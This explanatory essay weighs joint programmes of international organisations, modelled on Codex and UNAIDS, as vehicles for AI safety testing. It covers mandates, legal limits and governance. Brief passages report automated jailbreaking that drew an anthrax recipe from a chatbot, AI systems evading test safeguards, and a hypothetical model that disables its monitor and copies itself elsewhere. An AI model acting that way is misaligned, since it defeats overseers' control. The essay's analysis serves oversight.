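# Joint programmes of existing international organisations as a model for AI safety coordination

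## What is a joint programme, and why is it discussed for AI safety?

A joint programme is a body or scheme that two or more existing international organisations run together under shared rules, without its own founding treaty. These parent organisations contribute staff, money and authority they already have. Since the early 1960s, for example, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) have together run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, where governments agree on international food standards. Joint programmes are discussed for AI safety because a growing number of governments want independent testing of the most powerful AI systems, and negotiating a new international organisation can take years.

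What the parent organisations can share depends on their mandates, which are the tasks and powers that member states have given them. WHO's mandate, for example, covers health but not inspecting power stations. Its governing body is the World Health Assembly, where delegates of all member states meet each year to set policy and the budget. Its secretariat is the permanent staff who carry out the Assembly's decisions. WHO is also a treaty body, meaning here an organisation founded on a treaty that states must sign and ratify. (Human-rights lawyers use the term for committees that monitor treaties.) Codex has no such treaty. The governing bodies of FAO and WHO created it by their own decisions, so it works within mandates that states had already granted.

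### Four ways to build one

Codex is a standing joint body: governments are its members, and they meet in regular session to adopt the standards themselves.

UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS, began work in 1996. Several UN organisations co-sponsored it and gave it resources, along with its own secretariat, whose staff worked for the programme rather than for any one sponsor.

A joint expert group is a smaller arrangement. UN agencies have sponsored GESAMP, a group of marine scientists, since 1969. Its members serve as individuals rather than government delegates, and they advise the sponsoring agencies on matters such as equipment that treats ships' ballast water.

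The loosest arrangement is a shared fund. Two or more UN agencies agree on one work plan and one budget, donors pay into the fund, and each agency does its share of the work through its own offices. UNFPA, the UN's population fund, and UNICEF, its children's fund, have worked this way against female genital mutilation since 2008. UN officials usually mean this arrangement when they say "joint programme".

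In a Codex-style body for AI, governments would adopt the testing standards themselves, and some would be judging their own countries' leading AI companies. An expert group keeps governments out of the judgement, but it relies on others for laboratories and money. A fund can start quickly, but it may have no staff dedicated to the shared work.

A joint body's sponsors and members do not determine what work it does. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and governments are its members, as they are of Codex. The IPCC does not run experiments or take measurements. Volunteer scientists read the published research and write up what it supports, and governments then approve the summaries line by line. This works because research groups around the world publish findings on the climate. There may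 be no published research on an unreleased AI model, and the company that built it may hold the only evidence until someone with access runs tests. An "IPCC for AI" and a body that tests AI models would therefore be separate projects, even if the same organisations sponsored both.

### What there would be to test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other programs, so an evaluator cannot clear it for a single use as a regulator clears a food additive. Today's frontier model will soon be ordinary, and the tests that were hard for it will be too easy for its successors. One recent example is Mythos, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking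 in AI*, Anthropic kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. A few firms in the United States and China build most frontier models. *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* reports Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, as saying that the risks arise wherever someone deploys AI without adequate safeguards, not only at the frontier. He has a point, but helping a hundred governments to use AI safely takes different staff from examining a handful of models before release.

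An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. To find out what a system can do, testers might give it a series of hacking problems and count how many it solves. To learn how it behaves, they might give an agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) an ordinary task and watch whether it stays within set limits. To test safeguards, they try to get around them. The New York Times watched four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, which it refused to give. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it supplied a list of materials and a recipe. This is good evidence that the safeguard fails under sustained attack, but it would take another kind of test to find out whether a person who followed the recipe would end up with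 a weapon.

Some of this work suits an international body better than the rest. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* predicts that some evaluations for the most serious dangers will stay classified, while scientists standardise others for open international use. A programme with staff from dozens of countries could presumably do much more with the open evaluations than with the classified ones.

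For now the testing falls largely to AI safety institutes, government-backed technical bodies that evaluate AI systems, whatever their official names. Britain set up its institute in November 2023. The New York Times puts its staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million, compared with about $10 million this year for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. Many of the institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science (ITPro, *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*). Some also work together bilaterally. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments committed to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Even the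 best-funded institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A joint programme would have the same limitation unless states gave it more power.

### Why governments are asking now

The preference for existing bodies goes back to the first AI safety summit. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), states resolved to act on frontier AI "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) draws on the aftermath of disasters such as Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–08 to argue that governance created in response to a crisis works best when it uses existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems. This argument rests on a handful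 of cases, and the financial crisis only partly supports it. That crisis led to a new body, the Financial Stability Board, although the Board grew out of an older forum and has no founding treaty.

On 21 September 2026, the prime minister of Norway, the president of Finland and other leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), after incidents in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states both to "build on existing international mechanisms" and to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states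 when models cross capability thresholds.

The signatories did not explain how the two halves of that last request fit together. They can be read as a sequence, with existing bodies acting for now and a treaty body later. A joint programme would be another way to meet both, since it is a new institution made out of existing ones. Joint programmes have long set standards and convened states. Verification also requires access to the models, which no decision by two parent organisations can by itself oblige a private company to grant.

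The first list of signatories included twenty states and the European Commission, but not the United States, China or the United Kingdom. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* put the number at 32 states and the Commission by the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November.

That summit, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026, continued the discussion but did not settle the institutional question. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants states to develop it within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight. The framework is not meant to be a treaty. Gill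 described to Goldberg a set of features that countries with different laws could share: comparable evaluations and common terminology, lessons from serious incidents and near misses, stronger national testing capacity, and safeguards that outsiders can verify.

To keep evaluations comparable, someone has to maintain the tests, check that a result from Nairobi means the same as one from London, and retire tests that have become too easy for the models. Gill did not assign this work to anyone, and a joint programme is one candidate for it.

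The summit has less political weight than it may seem to. The Berliner Zeitung describes the outcome as a political appeal by the hosts, without firm funding (a proposed fund for AI capacity-building has no named donors), and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It also cites an article on international AI safety by Renata Dwan and Gill, who recall that neither country backed earlier central safety initiatives. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry the framework through 2027. The occasions for doing so that year include a UN meeting in New York in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December.

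### The UN's new AI bodies

The UN already has two new bodies for AI, but neither has the job of testing models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence assesses evidence, much as the IPCC does. It consists of 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity, according to UN News (2026), and it published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its work feeds into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss it. The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never before joined a debate on AI, the Berliner Zeitung reports.

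At the opening of the Dialogue in Geneva, a speaker asked the audience to welcome, among others, the "heads of the joint secretariat entities". The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* identifies them as Gill and the leaders of the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Existing UN organisations are therefore already pooling staff for AI governance. They do this to run meetings, which is very different from running evaluations, but the arrangement did not require ratification.

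The two bodies also show the difficulties a joint programme would face. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) calls them deliberately cautious and names three difficulties: too little money, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of any means of enforcement. A programme under UN parents would face all three, because the same states would fund and direct it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, told the UN, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025). *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointment of the panel's members the following February. The panel is a group of 40 scientists who review research, so a body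 that wants to examine American models would probably meet at least as much opposition from Washington.

Demand for more testing has nevertheless grown. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in the summer 2026 AI summits generally agreed that the world needs an independent evaluation ecosystem beyond the safety institutes.

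### How close the existing proposals come

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, observes that many UN entities touch on AI, but each has a specific mandate and none covers the whole field. A joint programme would suit this problem, but none of the report's headings names one. The remedies listed in the headings are a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity network, a fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat, followed by a reflection headed "An international AI agency?".

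*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, published by the NYU Center on International Cooperation in January 2026, suggests that the Dialogue produce a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework. Regulators and the scientific panel would develop the framework together, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. This would give evaluators a common method, but someone would still have to employ them.

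In PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, observes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. He proposes a small standing evaluation unit, built from assets the UN already owns, such as its International Computing Centre, and mandated through the UN's current reform drive. The labs would extend to this unit the voluntary agreements they already honour in Britain and the United States. He argues that they would have reason to do so because they want the trust of markets beyond those two countries and would like to avoid a patchwork of national deals.

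This account of the incentives is plausible, but it comes from a short opinion essay with no budget or staffing plan, and Accascina's precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency, is a poor fit for his proposed unit. The agency is a treaty body whose inspectors work inside nuclear facilities under binding agreements with states, whereas his unit would depend on invitations from companies. The unit would also not quite be a joint programme, because it would belong to the UN alone rather than to two or more organisations.

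Others want a new agency or a treaty, though *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns against an overly broad agency without a specific mandate. A joint programme for frontier AI would fall somewhere between Accascina's unit and a new agency. Its designers have to draw on precedents, chiefly the schemes in which existing organisations have assessed food chemicals, medicines and ship equipment made by private firms.

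## How can existing organisations pool their mandates without a new treaty?

Two international organisations can create a joint programme in four legal steps, without ratification by national parliaments. Each organisation's governing body votes to set up the programme. The organisations then approve common statutes or sign a memorandum of understanding. One of them acts as host, employing the programme's staff and signing its contracts. The founding rules set out who may join and how members can leave. Codex, the food-standards body that FAO and WHO founded in 1961–62, is an example, though its founders left one matter open.

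### The votes and the statutes

According to FAO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission*, the FAO Conference, the assembly of all FAO members, established the Commission in 1961 under Article VI.1 of the FAO Constitution. That article lets the Conference set up commissions, including joint ones with other intergovernmental organisations, so the votes of members' delegates were enough. Conventions fall under Article XIV and bind only the states that accept them. WHO's Executive Board and a joint conference on food standards made their recommendations in 1962, and the World Health Assembly also approved the Commission's statutes. The Commission held its first session in 1963.

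An AI programme could move about as fast if its parent organisations' meeting schedules allowed. The World Health Assembly meets every year, but ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, holds its highest decision-making conference only every four years. The latest closed in Doha on 27 November 2026, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. If ITU were a parent, the programme's supporters would have to work through its Council, which governs between conferences, or wait until 2030.

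The statutes of the Codex Alimentarius Commission have ten articles. Article 1 sets the Commission's purpose, which includes protecting consumers' health and ensuring fair practices in the food trade. Protecting health fits WHO's mandate, while fair trade practices are closer to FAO's. The Commission reports to both organisations through their directors-general. It may write its own rules of procedure, but these take effect only once both directors-general approve them. It can only recommend changes to the statutes, so WHO and FAO keep control of its purpose.

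A memorandum of understanding serves a similar purpose and is more flexible. The UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed UNAIDS in 1994, and the six original sponsors then signed a memorandum among themselves. The heads of organisations can sign and amend a memorandum quickly, though each head still needs authority from their organisation's governing body.

### The host, and the rules for joining and leaving

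The Codex statutes do not make the Commission a legal person, meaning a body that can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. The Commission therefore has to rely on the legal status of its parent organisations, FAO and WHO. Under Article 9 of the statutes, FAO administers the programme's budget for both organisations, following FAO's financial regulations. Under the Commission's rules of procedure, the two directors-general appoint its secretary from the staff of their organisations.

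A host also lends its immunities, which protect an organisation's premises, papers and staff from national courts and police. UN specialised agencies such as WHO and ITU get theirs mainly from a 1947 convention. Immunities would matter more to an AI programme than to Codex, because the programme's files could include working methods for breaking a model's safeguards. The United States never joined the 1947 convention and instead protects the agencies under a 1945 domestic law. In a 2019 case against the International Finance Corporation, the Supreme Court ruled that this law gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which generally does not cover commercial activities. A WHO evaluator who signed a confidentiality agreement with a Californian company might therefore have less protection in California than in Geneva. The UN itself would be a safer host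 in this respect, because the United States did join the separate 1946 convention that covers it.

Any state that belongs to FAO or WHO can join Codex by notifying either organisation's director-general, so a state that leaves one can stay in Codex through the other. The United States, for example, has left WHO but can stay in Codex as long as it belongs to FAO. Regional economic organisations such as the European Union can also join. When such an organisation votes, it casts one vote for each of its member states present, and those states do not vote themselves. UN members that belong to neither FAO nor WHO may attend as observers on request.

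None of the ten articles covers how a parent organisation could leave, or what would then happen to staff, money and unfinished work. For food standards, the two parents could probably negotiate these terms if one decided to leave. An AI programme might be halfway through testing an unreleased model when one parent withdrew, so its founders would want a notice period and a rule on who keeps the confidential results.

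### Why WHO could not ask about nuclear weapons

Parent organisations can pass on to a joint programme only powers they already have. The main authority on this limit is *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), from the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. In May 1993, WHO's World Health Assembly asked the court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, in view of the effects on health and the environment. The judges declined to answer by eleven votes to three, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*.

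A UN agency may put a question to the Court if the agency is authorised to do so, the question is a legal one, and it arises within the scope of the agency's activities. WHO met the first two conditions but not the third.

The judges read the 22 functions listed in WHO's constitution fairly generously. In their view, WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, or of any other hazardous activity, and may take preventive measures. But a bomb has the same effects on health whether a state uses it lawfully or not, so WHO does not need to settle the law to do its work. The Assembly had reasoned that preventing nuclear war was the only way to deal with its health effects, and that prevention required legal clarity. The Court answered that WHO could undertake only prevention that fell within its listed functions.

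The Court based this reasoning on what it called the "principle of speciality". A state has general competence, whereas an international organisation has the powers that its members gave it for a particular purpose. It can also have implied powers, which are not written in any article but are needed to achieve that purpose. The Court did not think that WHO needed a power to address the legality of nuclear weapons. It also considered the division of work in the UN Charter, under which the UN has general powers, including over disarmament and the use of force, and each specialised agency has a sector. If an agency could address the law on any weapon that might affect its objectives, the idea of a specialised agency would have almost no meaning.

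The Assembly had passed its resolution by the required majority, but the Court held that a resolution can be properly adopted and still exceed an organisation's powers. On the same day, the Court did answer a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has broader powers.

A joint programme can combine the mandates of its parent organisations but cannot extend them. If WHO may study effects on health and ITU may work on telecommunications, their joint programme may do both, and it could handle a case that involves both, such as an attack on hospital networks. It could not take up a subject outside both mandates.

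The opinion is advisory and concerned a request to the Court rather than a working programme, which may limit its weight. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* records that Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma dissented. The Court also accepted that each organ initially decides its own jurisdiction. If an AI programme's mandate were doubtful, some member states would probably refuse to pay for it long before a court reviewed it.

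The Court's reasoning also leaves more room for AI testing than the result suggests. An evaluator measures what a model can do and what harm might follow. This is much closer to the health effects WHO may study than to the legal question it could not ask, so WHO could reasonably test whether a chatbot helps people make a pathogen. The Court also considers an organisation's later practice when it shows that members agree on what their constitution means. It would not treat the 1993 resolution as such practice, and noted that states had opposed it. A consensus for AI testing among each parent organisation's members would therefore be a stronger legal basis than a narrow majority.

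### What each candidate parent could bring

States can draw an AI mandate narrowly, as they did for ITU. It adopted its first resolution specifically on AI in 2022, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. Resolution 214, published as *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), covers AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies), and much of the work it authorises is about using AI to make networks more efficient. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB) had been wary of any expansion into AI and supported the resolution's approach because it stayed within ITU's existing competence.

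In 2026 the United States tried to narrow the mandate further. Its proposal for Doha would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in Resolution 214 and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists the AI priorities that delegates agreed on: secure and interoperable use, international standards, and help for developing countries in building skills. The outcome of the American proposal is harder to establish because, according to CircleID, only authorised ITU users can read the provisional Final Acts.

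The table compares ITU with five other possible parent organisations. UNESCO is the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of mostly wealthy democracies that coordinates economic policy.

| Parent | What it may do about AI | What it could contribute | United States, December 2026 | China | United Kingdom | EU states |
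|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | AI related to telecommunications and ICTs (Resolution 214, 2022) | Technical standards, knowledge of networks | Member | Member | Member | All |
| WHO | Anything within its health functions, including the health effects of hazardous activities | Experts on pathogens, guidance on AI in medicine | Left in January 2026 | Member | Member | All |
| UNESCO | Its non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Methods for assessing ethical impact, links to research ministries | Member until 31 December | Member | Member | All |
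| IAEA | AI where it bears on nuclear energy, safety or safeguards | Experience of inspection, experts on nuclear material | Member | Member | Member | All |
| OECD | Economic and science policy (Convention of 1960), non-binding AI Principles (2019) | Incident data, policy data, a network of experts | Member | Not a member | Member | Most |
| United Nations | General powers under the Charter; its AI panel and Dialogue cover non-military uses | The broadest mandate, staff who already serve the panel | Member | Member | Member | All |

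Some of these contributions are more modest than they look. A testing programme could use the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to choose what to test for, but the monitor collects incidents reported by the world's media, so it will not include near misses that companies do not disclose. UNESCO's Recommendation covers a broad range of subjects, but it gives the organisation no power over a company that ignores it.

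### Which governments are still members

The American entries in the table have changed quickly. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but the United States reserved the right to leave on one year's notice when it joined in 1948, and it says it left on 22 January 2026. In July 2025 it notified UNESCO that it would leave on 31 December 2026, which would be its third departure. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from another 66 bodies, including the IPCC and UNFPA, which is one of the two agencies behind the joint fund against female genital mutilation. ITU, the IAEA and the OECD were not on that list.

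The United States remains active at ITU. In November 2026 it won a seat on the Council for 2027–2030, as did China and the United Kingdom, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). At the start of 2027, the United States would have no way to join an AI programme run by WHO and UNESCO alone. If ITU were also a parent and the founders copied the "and/or" rule from Codex, the United States would be eligible. The same rule would let China join a programme with the OECD as one of its parents.

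States that belong to a parent organisation won't necessarily support its AI work. On 25 November 2026 a UN General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution that would confirm the UN as a forum for states to discuss civilian AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A testing programme would require much more of states than discussion does, and if the UN were one parent, the programme would need a vote there and another at the second parent.

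### Who would cover loss of control?

Loss of control is a good test of the combined mandates. It means that an AI system does something its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. For example, a general-purpose model working on an ordinary programming task in a company's data centre might switch off the software that monitors it and copy itself to a server elsewhere. No one would have fallen ill, so WHO would have little basis for acting, and the IAEA would have even less. UNESCO could name the ethical principles at stake. ITU could point out that the model travelled over a network, but the Court rejected this kind of argument when WHO reasoned from the effects of a weapon to the law on its use.

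The OECD comes closer. Its founding convention covers science and technology policy, which is probably broad enough to include a study of such failures, and its members could commission one, but China is not a member. The UN has broad enough powers and includes nearly every state, but it has not given this task to its scientific panel or to anyone else.

Splitting the work by sector would also weaken testing. Experts at WHO could test a model's knowledge of viruses, those at the IAEA its knowledge of nuclear material, and those at ITU its skill at attacking networks. Tests for loss of control cover more general abilities, such as carrying out long tasks unaided, recognising when a test is under way, and concealing actions. These abilities would make a model more dangerous in all three sectors, but no sectoral agency has a clear mandate to test for them.

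Founders could close this gap most directly by making the UN one of the parent organisations, through a resolution of the General Assembly. They could also ask the members of another parent organisation to adopt a broader decision on AI, as far as its constitution allows. To go further, they would have to amend that constitution. At WHO, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the World Health Assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of member states under their own constitutional procedures. This is nearly as slow as a new treaty, and speed was the main reason for choosing a joint programme.

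None of these routes would by itself require a company to hand over a model, because no organisation in the table has that power.

### The UN system's own view

The *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) is a review by UN organisations of their own position. A working group of more than 40 entities, co-led by ITU and UNESCO, prepared it for the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, which brings together the heads of UN organisations. The paper concludes that existing instruments provide a "strong foundation" and that UN bodies have already tested the functions AI governance needs, from research and standard-setting to monitoring. It recommends a "networked approach" that builds on current initiatives, partly because new international law develops much more slowly than the technology.

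On the last point, the white paper supports joint programmes, at least as a method. It is much weaker evidence that the existing mandates are sufficient, because the organisations were in effect reviewing themselves, and few would volunteer that their mandates fall short. The paper also surveys the organisations' functions rather than their powers. UN bodies know how to audit airline regulators and shipping administrations, but this does not give any of them the right to audit an AI laboratory. The working group recognised part of the problem and warned that lessons from aviation, shipping and nuclear energy may not carry over to AI because AI systems are decentralised. Frontier models are less decentralised than AI in general, since only a few firms build them.

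The *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024) recommends that UN organisations "invest in and develop in-house granular and comprehensive AI expertise" and set up sandboxes (controlled settings for trying things out) to help develop common approaches to risk assessment. Presumably the organisations did not have enough of either in 2024. No recommendation in the summary gives any organisation the job of testing general-purpose models. The May 2024 version does mention such models, and in it the working group admits that their risks are especially hard to define in full.

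*Moving beyond competition*, by the Cambridge researchers Turobov, Coyle and Harding, reached a similarly hopeful view from outside the UN. It analysed 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, using ChatGPT to help sort the themes, and found that the four organisations' approaches complement one another. The documents stop in March 2024, and because they are statements of policy, they can show that the organisations do not contradict each other but not that any of them has the authority to do a particular job. The researchers recommend cooperation in agriculture, education, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and health care, where they expect security concerns to be smaller. Of these, only cybersecurity is close to the problem of loss of control, and it would cover a model's break-in to a computer system but not why the model attempted it.

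## Who decides, and who answers for the results?

An agency that takes part in a joint programme answers to two boards. The programme's board decides what the programme should achieve, while the agency's own board controls the staff and much of the money. This double accountability is the main weakness of joint programmes, and UNAIDS has had to work with it for thirty years.

### Why WHO lost the lead on AIDS

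From 1987 WHO led the UN's work on AIDS through its Global Programme on AIDS. By the early 1990s the World Bank, UNICEF and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) had AIDS projects of their own, and donors complained that the agencies competed for money and gave governments conflicting advice. At the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which coordinates the UN's economic and social work, the case for a special programme rested partly on the epidemic's social and cultural roots, on denial and complacency, and on discrimination against people with HIV (ECOSOC, 1995). WHO was poorly placed to deal with many of these problems because it worked mainly through health ministries and had little influence over schools, prisons or employment law.

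In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, made up of WHO's member states, asked WHO's director-general to study a joint programme, and ECOSOC (1993) backed the request. Representatives of six agencies then wrote the proposals, according to a United Nations (1994) report to UNDP's board. The agencies' role in planning their own coordination may help to explain why the plan left them so much freedom. Sankaran wrote in *United Nations Moving Ahead On Consolidation of AIDS Programs* that the programme would link the six organisations' AIDS activities, but the programme did not merge the organisations themselves.

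### Board, committee and director

The founding text of UNAIDS is ECOSOC resolution 1994/24, *Joint and co-sponsored United Nations programme on human immunodeficiency virus/acquired immunodeficiency syndrome* (1994). The programme was to lead the global response, build agreement on policy, and help the UN and national governments strengthen their own work, according to the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation, which represents non-governmental organisations (NGOs) on the programme's board. None of these tasks gave the programme the power to order an agency to act.

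The UNAIDS Programme Coordinating Board consists of 22 governments from all regions, the co-sponsoring agencies (now 11) and five NGOs (Cronin and Kamioka, *Review of the Management and Administration of the Joint United Nations Programme*, 2019). All members take part in discussions, but only the governments can vote. The board usually decides by consensus, so agencies and NGOs can still influence a text before it comes to a vote.

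The heads of the agencies meet separately in the Committee of Cosponsoring Organizations, which discusses plans and budgets before they reach the board. The board also asks the committee for proposals. In December 2023, for example, it asked the committee and the executive director for a new operating model, according to UNAIDS's *Terms of Reference* (2026). The director and the head of the International Labour Organization, acting for the whole programme, convened a panel to work out recommendations. The committee helps the agencies reach agreement, but an agency head who agrees to something there still has to find the money for it within their own agency.

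The executive director runs the secretariat and reports to the board, but the UN secretary-general appoints the director on the co-sponsors' recommendation. The founding rules gave the board no express power to dismiss the director, so removal also depends in practice on the secretary-general. Cronin and Kamioka advised the board, which could not set such terms itself, to open a dialogue with the secretary-general about a term limit for directors and a written statement of what they must deliver.

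WHO hosts the secretariat and provides many of its administrative services. In 2019, the inspectors found that the two were still working under a letter of agreement last updated in 2001.

### From a board decision to an agency's staff

On 26 October 2026 the UNAIDS board approved a plan to shrink the secretariat and have the co-sponsoring agencies take over more of the technical work. The plan depends almost entirely on those agencies. According to *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026), the working group behind it wanted the agencies to be the main implementers of the technical work because they have expertise in many sectors and are present in more than 130 countries.

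The board's chair reports the decision to ECOSOC. Meanwhile, a task team from the secretariat, the co-sponsors and affected communities writes a costed plan and brings it back to the board. Everyone involved up to this point belongs to the joint programme, but 11 organisations must then turn the plan into jobs and budget lines, and the board has no authority over any of them.

UNESCO, for instance, works on HIV education in schools. Suppose the plan requires it to employ more specialists. UNESCO's director-general answers to its own Executive Board and General Conference, whose members decide how to spend a budget that is about to lose its American contributions. If they prefer to spend the money on literacy, UNESCO will not hire the specialists. The UNAIDS director can raise the matter in the committee of agency heads, and the UNAIDS board can express disappointment, but neither can instruct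 UNESCO to hire them.

Some of the same governments may sit on both boards without noticing the contradiction, because different ministries represent them. A country's health ministry often speaks for it at UNAIDS and its education ministry at UNESCO, while its finance ministry usually represents it at the World Bank. The Bank is also limited to lending to governments that want a loan.

A decision can also stall in the country offices, where agency staff have to fit HIV work around the other work their employer gives them. Cronin and Kamioka found that the secretariat's staff appeared to hold higher grades than staff at comparable health organisations in the UN, which could make it harder for them to work with colleagues from the co-sponsors. This matters because a coordinator without formal authority depends on goodwill.

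In December 2025 the board tried to make participation more realistic by recognising six agencies as lead co-sponsors (UNDP, WHO, UNICEF, the UN Population Fund, and the UN offices for refugees and for drugs and crime) and the other five, including UNESCO and the World Bank, as affiliates. A smaller core should be easier to coordinate, although each of the six still has its own board.

Delays like these would do more damage in AI testing. Suppose a joint programme decided in January to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, and the developer planned to release the model in March. If the programme relied on WHO to lend it two virologists and WHO had frozen recruitment, the developer could release the model before the programme had tested it.

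### What the reviewers found

Several evaluations had pointed to weak governance before the inspectors arrived. In 2009, the second independent evaluation of UNAIDS raised the question of how its board could hold agencies accountable when they had boards of their own. Cronin and Kamioka counted at least four independent assessments that mentioned governance deficiencies, specifically the board's lack of oversight, and found that nobody had addressed these deficiencies in substance.

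The two inspectors carried out their own review for the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that examines management across the UN system, usually through documents, questionnaires and interviews. These methods work well for checking whether an organisation has proper rules and follows them, but they cannot show whether stricter oversight would have prevented more HIV infections, and the inspectors did not claim that it would.

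One cause the inspectors identified was the wording of the board's working rules, which describe the board as the governing body on all "programmatic" issues. The inspectors thought people had read this word to mean that the board should discuss HIV policy but not how the secretariat was run. Executive directors had encouraged this narrow reading in their statements.

The UNAIDS board heard little from anyone independent. Secretariat staff presented auditors' and ethics officers' findings to the board as part of other reports, so the people under scrutiny were in effect delivering the results. Audit coverage looked minimal for an organisation with 78 country offices. UNAIDS was one of only five organisations in the inspectors' remit without an independent oversight committee.

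By then the board had seen how serious the consequences could be. In 2018, after allegations of bullying, sexual harassment and abuse, it set up an independent expert panel to examine the secretariat's leadership and culture and to find out why staff reported so little harassment. The panel held interviews, took written submissions and surveyed the staff. STOPAIDS, a British network of campaign groups, reports that 44 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women in the survey did not think the organisation's culture was effective in preventing harassment. The figures measure trust and can't establish how common harassment was or whether a particular allegation was true, but if nearly half the staff distrust a complaints system, many cases will go unreported.

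The panel blamed the leaders and concluded that they could not repair the damage. The executive director, Michel Sidibé, told the board that he would leave in June 2019, and he left in May. Although the board had commissioned the investigation and received its findings, the secretary-general again had the power to choose Sidibé's successor.

UNAIDS has since corrected many of these faults. The board set up a 14-member working group on the inspectors' recommendations, and the Joint Inspection Unit later cited the board's clear direction as an example of how governing bodies should respond. A separate evaluation office, created in 2019, reports to the board, which has allocated 1 per cent of annual spending to evaluation, according to the United Nations Evaluation Group. An external oversight committee now meets too, and at one meeting management asked it to help the board understand the programme's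 finances (UNAIDS, 2026).

These reforms make the secretariat more accountable to the board but do much less to make the co-sponsors accountable. The United Nations Evaluation Group's *Independent Evaluation of the UN system response to AIDS in 2016–2019* (2020) did assess the agencies' work against the programme's strategy and shared budget framework. An evaluation can show that an agency has not delivered, but someone with authority over that agency then has to act on the finding. Cronin and Kamioka suggested that the co-sponsors reconsider whether taking part still fitted their mandates, which is sensible advice but also shows that participation is close to voluntary.

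### The case for UNAIDS

Defenders of UNAIDS point first to its board. According to the United Nations Evaluation Group, UNAIDS is the only UN entity with civil society on its governing body, and the NGO seats include organisations of people living with HIV. The NGOs have no vote, but they can question governments at the meetings where decisions are made. Someone who has been refused treatment, or arrested for seeking it, knows things about a national AIDS programme that its health minister may not know or want to discuss.

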